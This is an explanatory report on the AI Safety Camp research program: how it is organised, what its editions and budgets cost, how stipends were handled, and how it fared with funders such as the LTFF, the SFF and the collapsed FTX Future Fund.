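# AI Safety Camp: how it kept costs low and why it struggled for funding

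## What AI Safety Camp is and who has paid for it

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a non-profit program in which small teams spend about three months, part-time and online, on a project in AI safety, which is work to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Most participants are students or people early in their careers who want to help reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The first camp took place on Gran Canaria in April 2018, and the eleventh ran online in the first months of 2026. The camp costs little per participant, but its organisers have publicly warned several times that it might have to close.

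In its appeal for the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp described itself as "part incubator and part talent funnel", and made a separate case for each. As an incubator, it gives unusual ideas a first team. That variety may appeal to a donor who doubts that anyone yet knows how to align AI (make it reliably do what people want). As a funnel, it brings newcomers into the field, where some of them find jobs. The organisers were modest about this second case. They wrote that many other programs now train newcomers, and that the field is shorter of salary money and managers than of trainees. But they expected demand for new people to return, and argued that rebuilding a closed program would cost more than keeping one running. A few successes among thirty projects might satisfy a donor who accepts the first case, while the second depends on what the ordinary participant went on to do.

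### From ten days in Spain to three months online

AI Safety Camp began as an in-person camp, where twenty participants in five teams met in Las Palmas for ten days after some weeks of preparation. A month later, AI Safety Camp explained that too few experts had time to train newcomers, so the camp would put them straight to work on concrete problems, with published papers as the eventual aim.

Two more residential camps followed, near Prague and in Madrid. The organisers planned the fourth for Toronto in May 2020 but moved it online when the pandemic came. From the fifth edition, they spread the work over several months. They returned to meeting in person only once, in October 2022, with eleven invited researchers near Prague.

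Participants in the early camps worked out their own topics and formed teams around them. Mentors picked the topics for the sixth edition, and since the eighth, each topic has come with someone to lead the work.

The first ten rows of the table are based on AI Safety Camp's own statistics on its editions. The last row comes from its home page for early 2026, *11th edition*.

| Edition | Dates | Place | Participants | Teams or projects |
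|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12–22 April 2018 | Las Palmas, Gran Canaria | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 4–14 October 2018 | near Prague | 27 | 10 |
| 3 | 26 April–5 May 2019 | Madrid | 28 | 9 |
| 4 | 1–10 May 2020 | online | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 23 January–30 May 2021 | online | 22 | 12 |
| 6 | 15 January–5 June 2022 | online | 45 | 13 |
| 7 | 9–18 October 2022 | near Prague | 11 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 January–18 June 2023 | online | 65, plus 14 leads | 16 |
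| 9 | 13 January–25 April 2024 | online | 122, plus 24 leads | 29 |
| 10 | 11 January–20 April 2025 | online | 156, plus 31 leads | 31 |
| 11 | 10 January–late April 2026 | online | no figure | 27 on the public list |

The organisers usually give the total for the first eight editions as 74 teams and 251 participants. The rows above also add up to 74 teams, but to 242 participants. There are other small discrepancies. For instance, AI Safety Camp counted fourteen teams, not sixteen, in a write-up of the eighth edition.

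The number of participants in the ninth edition is harder to establish, and it matters more, because the organisers ran that edition without pay and much of the later argument about money concerns it. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* gives the number as 159. The organisers' statistics show 146 people at the start (122 team members and 24 leads) and 108 team members at the end. Five of the 29 projects fell through and two split, leaving 26, which about 130 people completed, including leads. The cost per participant for that edition therefore varies by about a fifth depending on which count is used.

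### How a project gets its team

Each project is run by a research lead, whom the organisers now call a project lead. Nobody may lead more than two projects. To become a lead, someone with an idea and some research experience sends in a proposal, which the organisers help to improve and then accept or reject. The camp posts accepted proposals on its website, where applicants choose the ones they would like to join. The lead reads the applications, interviews promising candidates, picks the team, plans the work and helps to do it. AI Safety Camp warned applicants for the ninth edition that their research would go wrong. When that happens, the lead decides the new direction.

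The cycle takes most of a year. The organisers plan in August, take proposals in September and work on them with the leads in October. Team applications open in November, the leads choose their teams in December, and the projects run from mid-January to April. The leads do the interviews, which saves the staff a good deal of time. The staff still write feedback on every proposal, successful or not, a task AI Safety Camp called "very staff intensive and the biggest bottleneck in our system".

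The organisers admitted about three in five applicants for lead roles each time, taking 14 of 22 for the eighth edition, 24 of 40 for the ninth and 31 of 51 for the tenth. The share of applicants who joined teams varied more, at 65 of 219 for the eighth edition, 122 of 240 for the ninth and 156 of 418 for the tenth. So the camp is open by the standards of a research fellowship, but it turns most people away in most years.

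Team members of the eighth edition had to give at least ten hours a week, including a weekly meeting. The organisers lowered the minimum to five hours for the ninth, though leads could favour people with more time, and had raised it back to ten by the eleventh. Ten hours a week over that edition's fourteen weeks makes 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work, which a person can fit around a degree or a job. Erik Leklem, who donated to AI Safety Camp's appeal for its twelfth edition, wrote there that he was working on a camp project about mass movements for safe AI. He said the camp had helped push him to leave a career in the US government, where he had worked on national security, for a full-time one in AI safety.

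Projects vary widely. For the eleventh edition, one lead wanted to start a YouTube channel of short videos about losing control of AI. Another proposed to simulate a market in permits for large training runs, in which inspectors see only part of what companies do, and a third proposed to test how AI agents collude in simulated markets. The organisers ask only that each project have a plausible route to doing good, given reasonable assumptions. Leads don't have to share one view of the problem. The starting assumptions set out on the camp's home page range from the belief that aligning an AI with some human is not too hard to the belief that fully autonomous AI can never stay safe and that nobody should build it. This breadth is central to the case for the camp as an incubator, but it also means that almost any funder will find projects on the list that it would not have chosen.

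### The organisers

Three people appear repeatedly in the camp's funding history. Remmelt Ellen helped to launch the first camp and has been involved in every edition since, though only as an adviser in the second. He coordinates what the camp calls Stop/Pause projects, which aim to slow or halt the development of AI. On his profile on Manifund, a website where projects publish funding requests and donors pledge money to them, Ellen says he believes the problem of controlling artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas) has no solution. He also co-founded the Dutch branch of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and that supplied much of the early money for AI safety. He no longer considers himself part of the movement and has publicly criticised it for helping AI companies to grow.

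Linda Linsefors co-organised the first edition and returned for the eighth, ninth and tenth. In the ninth, she and Ellen were the only staff, and she looked after every project outside Stop/Pause. By comparison, the 2019 Madrid camp had eight organisers for 28 participants. Linsefors stepped down to an advisory role for the eleventh edition and has gone back to research.

Robert Kralisch joined for the tenth edition and took over the conceptual and technical research projects. While raising money during preparations for the eleventh, AI Safety Camp reported that he had given feedback on 31 proposals and accepted 19 of them. Stop/Pause projects, which are Ellen's area, had doubled to ten. That makes 29 projects in total, two more than the public list showed. Ellen's area is still the smaller one, but it has grown from about a sixth of the projects in 2024 and 2025, by his own estimate, to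 about a third in 2026.

Ellen and Kralisch now run the program together. They have asked for money for a twelfth edition, and by late November 2026 donors had put a little over $40,000 towards it on Manifund, nearly all of it in one gift. They have not confirmed, in the appeal or on Ellen's profile page, that the edition will go ahead. If it followed the schedule of earlier years, a camp starting in January 2027 would have opened team applications in November.

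### The funders

Institutions paid for most of the camp's early growth. Three of them had given it a total of $600,000 by July 2022, according to *AI Safety Camp*, an entry on the EA Forum (effective altruism's main discussion site) that Ellen himself last edited.

The first of these, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), is part of EA Funds, which pools donations from people in effective altruism and lets a few managers for each cause decide where the money goes. The LTFF's managers make mostly small grants, many to individuals, for work on catastrophic risks. They were already supporting the camp in 2019.

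The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly directs the money of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype. In each funding round, several evaluators, called recommenders, estimate how much good a further dollar would do for each applicant at each level of funding. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how far to trust each recommender with his money. Software turns the two sets of estimates into suggested grants, which Tallinn can adjust. An applicant can therefore do well if a few recommenders strongly support it, even without a majority. The 2025 round had twelve recommenders in three groups and ended in recommendations of $34.33 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that the camp's whole recommendation came from one of the three groups. Part of it was a matching pledge, a promise to add to what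 other donors gave.

The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders. It opened in early 2022 and had ended by November, when the exchange went bankrupt. By then it had become the camp's largest funder, providing nearly half of the $600,000. The loss affected the camp immediately. In its call for the eighth edition, AI Safety Camp told applicants that it could not promise team members stipends because a confirmed grant had fallen through.

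Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the largest grant-maker in AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy is not among the three institutions on the EA Forum's list, but according to AI Safety Camp, it granted $200,000 to a project on policy for high-risk AI that began in the camp's eighth edition.

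Since the end of 2023 the camp has also depended on individual donors, most visibly on Manifund. Their gifts range from $10 to $40,000, and some come from past participants. By the time of the appeal for the eleventh edition, the organisers wrote that they could not continue without private donors. The organisers have also covered part of the cost by going without pay. The write-up of the eighth edition included a request for funding for staff "who had to freeze their salary".

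The field had money. The sum that the SFF recommended in its 2025 round was more than a hundred times the camp's largest published budget, about $300,000 for an edition with full stipends. One donor to the eleventh edition was "quite confused why other donors aren't excited to fund AISC". Ellen answered that the organisers often found it confusing too. In some years they had got by on little, and in others a large grant or a rush of donations had suddenly arrived, so they could seldom plan one edition ahead. The bankruptcy of FTX explains one bad year. It does not obviously explain why the camp kept running short in later years, when funders could see a cheap program, a growing number of applicants and alumni who were willing to back it with their own money.

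## Budgets: how the camp kept its costs low

As the ninth edition approached in late 2023, the organisers were working as volunteers. They had frozen their funding from FTX in case the bankrupt exchange's estate demanded it back. To pay for a tenth edition, AI Safety Camp published two example budgets for an online camp and told donors that an amount between them would fund an intermediate version.

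| Line | Budget version | Normal version |
|---|---|---|
| Software and similar | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Organisers' salaries | $56,000 (2 people, 4 months) | $126,000 (3 people, 6 months) |
| Stipends | $0 | $185,000 |
| Total | $58,000 | $313,000 |

Both plans assume a salary of $7,000 per person per month, or $84,000 over a full year. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, a study the camp commissioned, Holton and Yagudin (2024) used the LTFF's grants database to estimate that supporting a grant-funded researcher in the field costs a similar amount, about $80,000 a year. But neither plan would have paid anyone for a full year. The two organisers in the budget version would have received $28,000 each.

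The stipend line is based on 40 research leads at $1,500 each and 125 team members at $1,000 each. Both headcounts are guesses about how far the camp would grow. An earlier posting of the same budget listed 120 team members, which gave $180,000 in stipends and made the total $5,000 too high. The organisers later raised the number of team members to 125 and left the total unchanged.

Stipends make up $185,000 of the $255,000 difference between the two versions. The other $70,000 would pay for ten more months of organisers' time. The organisers said that in the budget version they would do only the minimum needed to get the program started. They would give teams no continuous support once the projects were under way, and would have no time to evaluate the camp or improve the next one.

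Ellen and Linsefors (2024) wrote in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that $28,000 might be enough for an even cheaper, minimal version, in which they would help the leads get started over two and a half months and then let them continue on their own. At the camp's usual rate, $28,000 pays two people for two months.

### What later editions would cost

In the next appeal, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen offered donors four tiers. With $15,000, he and Kralisch would support ten projects without running a full edition. With $40,000, they would run an edition of 25 projects, and with $70,000, they could pay a third organiser and take 35. The top tier, $300,000, would cover 40 projects and stipends.

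These sums understate the cost because the organisers also had money left from past camps, which they conservatively estimated at $21,000. Adding it to the second tier gives $61,000, which exactly covers the two $30,500 salaries Ellen listed and leaves nothing for software. Adding it to the lowest tier gives $36,000, or the "basic income" of $18,000 each that he said the two of them would need.

AI Safety Camp estimated that basic operation of its twelfth edition would cost $126,000, including salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing power. A total of $180,000 would also give the organisers some financial runway and let them look for another organiser. Neither budget lists stipends.

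In the table below, the costs for the eleventh edition include the leftover $21,000. Most of the plans don't include the number of participants, so the row for the budget version uses the size of the ninth edition, and the row for the twelfth edition uses the size of the tenth. The rows for the eleventh assume six people per project, the average in the tenth. The last two columns are calculated and rounded.

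| Plan | Full cost | Projects | People | Cost per project | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edition 10, budget version | $58,000 | 29 | 146 | $2,000 | $400 |
| Edition 10, normal version | $313,000 | 40 | 165 | $7,800 | $1,900 |
| Edition 11, $15,000 tier | $36,000 | 10 | 60 | $3,600 | $600 |
| Edition 11, $40,000 tier | $61,000 | 25 | 150 | $2,400 | $410 |
| Edition 11, $70,000 tier | $91,000 | 35 | 210 | $2,600 | $430 |
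| Edition 11, $300,000 tier | $321,000 | 40 | 240 | $8,000 | $1,300 |
| Edition 12, basic operation | $126,000 | 31 | 187 | $4,100 | $670 |

Without stipends, a project costs about $2,000 to $4,000, or about $400 to $700 per participant. Full stipends at least triple both figures. In the discussion under the January 2024 appeal, Linsefors gave a range of $600 to $3,000 per participant. That is $60,000 to $300,000 divided by 100 participants, the number Holton and Yagudin assumed, though the ninth edition had more than 100.

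Ellen described the program as cost-efficient and scalable, but his tiers support the claim of scalability only up to a point. Going from ten projects to 25 adds $25,000, or about $1,700 for each extra project. Going from 25 to 35 adds $30,000, or $3,000 each, because two organisers have reached their limit and the camp has to pay a third.

The cost of a basic edition has also risen. It was $58,000 in the plan for the tenth edition and $61,000 in the plan for the eleventh, then more than doubled to $126,000. If 30 projects each used the full $1,000 for tools, $96,000 would remain for salaries. That would pay two organisers for nearly seven months each at the 2023 rate, compared with little more than four months in the earlier plans. The organisers' calendar runs from August to April, so the earlier budgets were probably close to the least they would accept, and the new one is probably closer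 to what the work requires.

### Where the savings come from

Meeting online removes the most obvious costs, venues and plane tickets, but it has also reduced mixing between teams. Linsefors (2025) wrote in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* that the organisers had tried to make up for this with joint activities, but most participants were too busy with their own project and the rest of their lives. People now mainly get to know their own team, though they know it well after months of working together.

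A residential camp on too little money can also go badly. Ellen considers the third and fourth editions, which both had very small budgets, the weakest. He was burned out during the third, which was spread across rooms in a Spanish hotel, and the organisers had to move the fourth online at short notice. In 2023 they wrote that they might bring back the in-person version if they had enough money, so they evidently don't think the online format is better in every way.

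Letting research leads choose their own teams saves a lot of staff time. Handling team applications took more time than any other part of running the camp. According to AI Safety Camp, reviewers were often unsure how to judge whether an applicant suited a project that needed particular skills, whereas leads usually know whom they want to work with for three months. In the earlier process, which Linsefors called "kind of a mess", participants formed teams around their own ideas, and sometimes the members of a team seemed to want the same thing but didn't. Linsefors credits much of the camp's growth to selection by leads and the simpler way of forming teams. Participants no longer help to invent the projects, a loss she considers worth accepting.

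Relying on leads also spares the camp from competing for senior researchers, who are scarce. In the discussion under the January 2024 appeal, Linsefors explained that the camp finds people to work on a lead's idea, and the lead gives time in return. Many leads are unknown in the field, and the lead isn't always the most senior person on the team. She raised the objection that inexperienced people would be leading inexperienced people. She answered that planning and leading one project is much easier than general mentoring, that the organisers help with the plan when necessary, and that leads have to take an active part in the work.

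That last requirement shifts a lot of work from the paid staff to the project leads. The organisers asked leads in the eleventh edition for at least ten hours a week (*Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*, 2025). Forty leads working that minimum for fourteen weeks would put in 5,600 hours, or about 35 months of full-time work. The normal version of the late-2023 budget includes eighteen months of organisers' time, so the leads would supply roughly twice as much labour as the staff. Their work would cost the camp $60,000 if it paid full stipends, or nothing if it paid none.

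Participants keep their jobs or courses, so the camp doesn't have to support them while they take part. Working part-time also means they produce less research. Linsefors wrote that three months of part-time work isn't a lot, especially when a new team has to spend some of it learning to work together. She expects the lessons and contacts participants take away to matter more than the research. A few teams continue afterwards, and her favourite example is AI Standards Lab, which continues a project from the eighth edition.

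### What the ninth edition cost its organisers

Ellen and Linsefors wrote that they were organising the ninth edition "without funds". They had no money for salaries, but the camp still had $99,000 from the SFF, earmarked for stipends. In their 2023 call for project leads, *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp*, the organisers expected this to cover about 60 participants, at $1,000 per team member. In the end, 122 team members and 24 leads took part. Paying them all at the usual rates would have taken $158,000, so some must have gone without stipends, whether by choice or not. When the edition ended, AI Safety Camp reported that the stipend pot was "empty or very close to empty", although the accounts were not yet final.

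The edition therefore cost about $101,000 in cash, if software came to the usual $2,000. That is about $690 for each of the 146 people who started. The organisers' time comes on top, and the camp's own salary rate gives a way to price it. The difficulty is how many months to count:

- At four months each, as in the budget version, their work was worth $56,000.
- At six months each, as in the normal version, it was worth $84,000.
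- At nine months each, for the whole calendar from August to April, it was worth $126,000. This is probably too high, since it assumes that both worked full-time throughout.

The full cost was therefore between $157,000 and $227,000, or roughly $1,100 to $1,600 per person. Between a third and a little over half of that was work that was unpaid at the time, so a donor who looked only at cash spending would have greatly underestimated the cost of the edition.

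The organisers may have recovered that cost later. In mid-2024, Ellen wrote that they had found money to cover "backpay plus edition 10 salaries", as well as some stipends for people in low-income countries and a trial organiser, but he gave no amounts. If the backpay covered all their work, Ellen and Linsefors had in effect lent the camp their wages, with no assurance of getting them back. They had written in January that they had no personal runway left for another unpaid edition.

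Because the money was earmarked for stipends, participants were paid while the two people running the program received nothing. The organisers, who later ranked stipends as the least important thing to fund, could not move the money to where they thought it would do the most good.

This estimate for the ninth edition is rough, but it rests partly on money that the camp had and used. The published budgets are the organisers' fundraising plans, and a tier can reflect what they think donors will give as much as what the work costs. Holton and Yagudin also relied on the organisers' proposed budgets, of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, rather than a record of spending when they estimated what the camp spends to produce a new researcher. The $21,000 left over before the eleventh edition suggests that earlier camps spent somewhat less than they received, but the organisers gave no breakdown by edition.

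### Running a large camp with two or three people

The ninth edition had one organiser for every 73 people, compared with one for every three or four in Madrid. AI Safety Camp took this as proof that two people could run the program if necessary, which was true in the sense that the edition took place and most projects finished.

Some of the work suffered. The organisers admitted that, as volunteers, they had to settle for a good-enough check of the proposals. By their account, they rejected a third of the proposals for restricting AI development and a fifth of the others. Their statistics show that a larger share of applicants, two in five, did not become leads, perhaps because some withdrew. Linsefors wrote that with more staff the organisers could do more to help leads improve their projects. She also mentioned a participant in the previous edition who regretted joining because they would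 have learned more by spending the time on other things, but she said many alumni had told her how useful the camp was. One complaint is weak evidence, but more staff time on proposals might prevent weak projects.

Growth also puts the most strain on staff at the proposal stage. Everyone who applies on time to lead a project gets written feedback and at least one call with an organiser, and applications to lead more than doubled between the eighth edition and the tenth. While preparing the eleventh, the organisers told donors that they wanted more time to make applicants examine their core assumptions, but that they would start recruiting a third organiser only if donors gave more than $40,000 for future salaries. In the appeal for the twelfth edition, they similarly promised to test research assumptions more rigorously.

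Having so few staff also made the camp vulnerable to departures. The operations coordinator left in 2023, after the salaries stopped. Linsefors left after the tenth edition, but not over money. She wrote that she was tired of organising and usually loses interest after running the same event a couple of times.

Linsefors has also argued that the camp needs at least one person committed to running it for the long term. Without one, she guessed, it would have about a 50% chance each year of dying out because nobody would be there to organise it. At that rate, it would have a one in eight chance of lasting three years. Ellen has filled this role since the start, and in early 2025 Linsefors thought it too soon to say whether Kralisch could take it over. The camp has never gone without Ellen long enough to test her estimate, but Linsefors had seen other organisers come and go, and the budgets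 give some reason to take her worry seriously. It is hard to recruit someone for the long term with about $30,000 for part of a year and no promise of another edition.

Ellen wrote to a donor that financial stability isn't "sexy" but determines whether an organiser can commit fully and plan ahead or has to improvise. The higher tier for the twelfth edition includes money for the edition after it, which none of the tiers for the eleventh did.

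### Stipends

The standard stipend is $1,500 for a lead and $1,000 for a team member. At ten hours a week for fourteen weeks, that is about $11 and $7 an hour, well below wages in most rich countries. The camp offers stipends only to people who say the money would help their work. Administrative fees add 9%.

When the camp can't afford stipends for everyone, it pays leads first, then team members in low-income countries, then everyone else. For the tenth edition, Ellen estimated that stipends would take at most $36,000 for leads, $28,000 for team members in low-income countries and $78,000 for everyone else. The camp had no money for the last group, which is apparently what the organisers meant when they said that stipends for that edition were restricted to low-income countries. Ellen later reported that the camp had offered $1,000 each to 42 team members from low-income countries, 50% more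 than he had forecast. It turned down 81 other requests. When the camp called for leads for the eleventh edition, it had no stipend money and said that even if a grant arrived in time, only people in low-income countries would benefit. Some of the matching money from the SFF later went towards such stipends, team expenses and a $10,000 salary raise.

Ellen argued for paying stipends more widely because people who have accepted money are less likely to drift away, and because stipends let young researchers concentrate on the project instead of taking side jobs. He also argued that this would reduce the load on the organisers. Chris Leong, who led a project on using AI to give wise advice, wrote that the stipend had made him less anxious about money and so more able to focus on the work.

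John Salter questioned whether the stipends were worth the cost. In a January 2025 comment on Ellen's *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"* (2025), he wrote that prospective funders might suspect that stipends made up over 80% of the costs and produced less than 20% of the benefit. Linsefors replied two days later and largely agreed. She calculated that stipends were 76% of the cost of the fully funded version, and thought they provided "not much more than 20%" of the value. She wrote that they came last in the order of priorities because they were the least cost-effective part of the camp.

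Her 76% matches the appeal, where $230,000 of the $300,000 was for stipends. Counting the $21,000 left over from earlier camps would lower the share to 72%. If her figures are about right, the remaining quarter of the budget produces about four-fifths of the value, and a dollar spent on running the camp does about thirteen times as much good as a dollar spent on stipends. That ratio is weak evidence, since the value estimate is one organiser's impression. It also compares averages, and once the organisers' salaries are covered, the next dollar spent on running the camp might do less for the program than the first ones did.

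Linsefors argued that stipends were less necessary than the rest of the budget but could still be worth paying for. She thought stipends for people from low-income countries probably were, but would rather have put the money for other stipends towards runway for future camps. Tristan Williams, a former lead who gave $100 to the eleventh edition, held a similar view. He saw reasonable doubt about stipends, but thought it obvious that the organisers should get the funding they needed to be paid.

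The camp chooses whom to help by country because it doesn't have the staff to look into each request. This is a crude way to find the people who need help, since a student in Cambridge may struggle to buy food while one in a poorer country has support from their parents. Ellen thought the results were good on the whole, and a few of the recipients had written to say that they were short of money.

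Judging by applicant numbers, the camp can fill its places without stipends for all. In spring 2024, with little stipend money left, it announced that if only some money came in, people from low- and middle-income countries would have priority. Team applications for the tenth edition still rose by about three-quarters. SPAR, another part-time program for people new to AI safety research, runs without stipends, and Ellen accepts that the online camp has managed without them too. Applicant numbers don't show whether stipends keep people from dropping out, and the ninth edition, which paid them, still lost about one team member in nine before the end. The numbers also don't show how many people never applied because they could not afford to give up ten hours a week.

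## Grant records: the money received, frozen and lost

By late 2023, the only grant money the camp could still spend was for stipends. Institutions had given it far more since 2021 than before, but the organisers could not use most of what was left.

### The awards

The first two awards in the table below came from the LTFF and appear in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) and in a list published that November by Habryka (2019), one of the fund's managers. The 2021 awards come from EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the December 2022 stipend grant, and the last row comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 announcement. The FTX figure is less direct and comes from the EA Forum entry that Ellen edited, which puts the FTX Future Fund's share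 at nearly half of $600,000.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | LTFF | $25,000 | Helping new alignment researchers become productive | 2.9% |
| November 2019 | LTFF | $29,000 | "AI Safety Camp #5" | 6.2% |
| April 2021 | LTFF | $85,000 | A virtual and physical camp | 5.1% |
| Second half of 2021 | SFF | $130,000 | General support | 1.4% |
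| By July 2022 | FTX Future Fund | just under $300,000 | – | – |
| December 2022 | LTFF | $72,500 | Stipends for the 2023 virtual camp | 0.6% |
| 2025 | SFF | $90,000, plus up to $110,000 in matching money | General support | 0.6% |

The last column is calculated. The December 2022 "round" covers sixteen months of LTFF grants. The camp's share of both funders' grants fell, mainly because their totals grew much faster than its awards did.

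Most of the money came between April 2021 and July 2022, when the three funders awarded the camp about $500,000, compared with $54,000 from the two grants of 2019. An organiser who planned staff and stipends based on that period would have had good reason to think the camp was secure.

The table is probably missing at least one award. The four grants made before FTX's add up to $269,000, which leaves the table's total for July 2022 at least $31,000 short of the EA Forum's figure of $600,000. The labels are also unreliable, because the next camp after November 2019 was the one planned for Toronto, which the organisers now count as the fourth, not the fifth. The table doesn't cover the SFF's rounds from 2022 to 2024 or its 2026 round, so the gap before 2025 isn't evidence that the SFF gave nothing in those years.

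Lists of grants also leave out refusals, which are more common than grants. The LTFF turned down over 60% of the applications it received between January 2022 and April 2023. It also had 52 grantees, who shared $1.41 million, ask it not to publish reports on their grants. Lists of grants also don't show which funders the camp chose not to approach. Ellen wrote that the camp had not applied to Open Philanthropy's regular grant programs, because he thought it fitted none of them.

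### The FTX freeze

FTX collapsed in November 2022, less than nine months after the FTX Future Fund had launched publicly.

When a company goes bankrupt, its estate (the people who manage its remaining assets for its creditors) can try to recover money the company gave away beforehand. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a post on the blog Aceso Under Glass, whose author had received an FTX grant, explains that under US law this is easy for payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy. Earlier payments are harder to recover, but it is still possible. FTX's grant to the camp was at least three months old by November, so it probably fell outside the 90-day period.

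The organisers froze $255,000 in case the FTX estate asked for it. In December the LTFF awarded $72,500 for stipends in the eighth edition. Early in 2023 the organisers sent Open Philanthropy a short application for a grant to replace the FTX money. Open Philanthropy turned them down, and Ellen knew of at least one other organisation it had also turned down.

In June 2023 the organisers froze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and Ellen and Linsefors ran the ninth edition unpaid.

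The frozen grant and the frozen salaries were probably the same money. At the camp's usual $7,000 a month, a year's salary for three people comes to $252,000, almost exactly the sum the organisers had set aside. If they were the same money, FTX had been paying for the staff while the LTFF and the SFF paid for participants, so losing FTX's funding took away the whole payroll.

So the camp could have had a lot of money in the bank and still been unable to pay anyone to run it. The frozen $255,000 FTX grant and the SFF's remaining $99,000 for stipends came to $354,000, more than the $313,000 the organisers wanted for a full tenth edition with stipends. But if they had spent the FTX money on wages and the estate had then demanded it, they would have had to find $255,000 elsewhere. Spending the SFF money on wages would have broken its terms. It is unclear where those terms came from, since the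 SFF's 2021 award was for general support. The $99,000 may have come from a different award, or the restriction may have been agreed separately.

Other organisations were just as cautious. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, set its FTX grant aside and returned it in 2024, less its legal and administrative costs. ARC's *Funding from FTX* calls this an easy decision because the center had spent little of the money and had other supporters happy to replace it. The camp also still had most of its grant, but no one had replaced that money. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university researchers, announced that it had given back all its FTX money after settlement proceedings. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds, repaid all $26.8 million it had received.

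The estate may never have intended to pursue a grantee as small as the camp. A commenter under *Habryka's quick takes* cited a court filing about the Effective Ventures settlement. The filing stated that suing the many smaller groups that had received FTX money through Effective Ventures would have cost too much to be worthwhile. This was little help to the organisers in 2023, when they had to decide whether to pay three salaries.

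The risk later faded. *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (Fortune, May 2024) reported that the estate had recovered as much as $16.3 billion and owed customers about $11 billion. The deadline for suing grantees passed that November, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the EA Forum. Any grantee who had neither been sued by then nor agreed to extend the deadline should have been safe.

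It is unclear what happened to the $255,000. Some of it may have gone towards the backpay that Ellen mentioned in mid-2024, though private donations could also have funded that. Before the eleventh edition, the organisers estimated that they had only $21,000 left, so by then they had either returned the frozen money, spent it, or kept it and left it out of the estimate.

### More applicants for the same money

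The camp lost its FTX money at a bad time to look for a replacement. Bergal and colleagues reported that the LTFF received an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. At the end of 2022, the fund's managers raised their standard for funding because there was less money overall for work on the long-term future. By their own scores, 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would have failed the new standard.

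By July 2023 the fund had about $993,000 in reserve and had been spending around $1 million a month. Its managers put roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met its standard on hold until they could raise more money. The camp's organisers had frozen their salaries just before this.

The LTFF was still paying for work that had started at the camp. Between April and June 2022, it gave three people a total of $34,000 for what it described as camp projects. It gave another $125,000 to Lucius Bushnaq and two colleagues to study modularity (how neural networks come to divide into separate parts). Bushnaq traced this work to the camp's sixth edition. Together, the four grants were worth more than twice the stipend grant of December 2022, and none of the money went to the people running the program.

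The fund was also willing to pay for training programs. In June 2022 it awarded $316,000 to SERI MATS, an eight-week program that pairs new alignment researchers with established mentors. That grant was one and a half times the total of the four LTFF awards to the camp in the table.

A shortage of money among funders explains the camp's funding problems in 2023 better than those in later years. The SFF recommended about $9.6 million in grants in the second half of 2021 and $34.33 million in 2025, a large increase even though the first figure covers only half a year. The camp's award rose from $130,000 to $200,000, but only $90,000 of the new award came without a matching condition.

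### How an SFF round arrives at an amount

An SFF award depends on how much good the recommenders expect each additional dollar to do and how much Tallinn trusts each recommender. That expected good usually falls as an applicant's most urgent needs are met.

A simplified example with invented scores shows why the awards can vary so much. Two recommenders each direct $100,000 to whichever option they score highest.

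| Use of $100,000 | Recommender X | Recommender Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 for the camp | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Second $100,000 for the camp | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Project A | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Project B | 4 | 8 | 6 |

X gives the camp $100,000 and Y funds Project B. If Tallinn trusts X with twice as much, the camp gets $200,000, because X values a second $100,000 for the camp above funding either project. If X doesn't take part the next year and Y directs all the money, the camp gets nothing, even if its work is just as good. A recommender who used the average scores would also give it nothing, because Project A has the highest average.

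In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a simulated recommender based on the mean of its twelve human recommenders' scores. This simulated recommender gave the camp nothing, as did the six recommenders in the main group and the three in the fairness group. All $200,000 came from the freedom group, made up of Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and an anonymous recommender. The fund published only group totals, which don't show how many of the three supported the camp.

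More than a dozen other applicants also got their whole award from that group, so the camp's result was not unusual. The SFF prefers projects that excite at least one recommender. This suits a program that backs unusual ideas, but it makes the camp's income depend heavily on who the recommenders are. Of the people named in the 2021 and 2025 rounds, only Mowshowitz took part in both.

The size of the budget can also affect how much an applicant receives. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had expected the freedom group to recommend between $2 million and $4 million, but the group recommended $13.99 million. With a budget nearer the original estimate, the camp might have received less, or nothing. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports what the SFF would have recommended with a larger budget, calculated from the recommenders' existing scores.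 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, would have received $220,000 more if the budget had grown by $5 million, and $1.21 million more if it had grown by $15 million.

The $200,000 had three parts:

- $20,000 was a speculation grant, an early award made before the round was finished.
- $70,000 was the rest of the money without a matching condition.
- $110,000 was a matching pledge, which would add a dollar for each dollar that the camp raised elsewhere by 31 March 2026.

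Applicants who agreed to take some of their money as a matching pledge got a boost in the calculation, because the software counted the good that the outside donations would do. The camp may therefore have been offered more in total than it would have received as an ordinary grant. In return, it could not collect more than half of the award until it found other donors, which it had to do while preparing and running the eleventh edition.

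### Three funders, two of them gone

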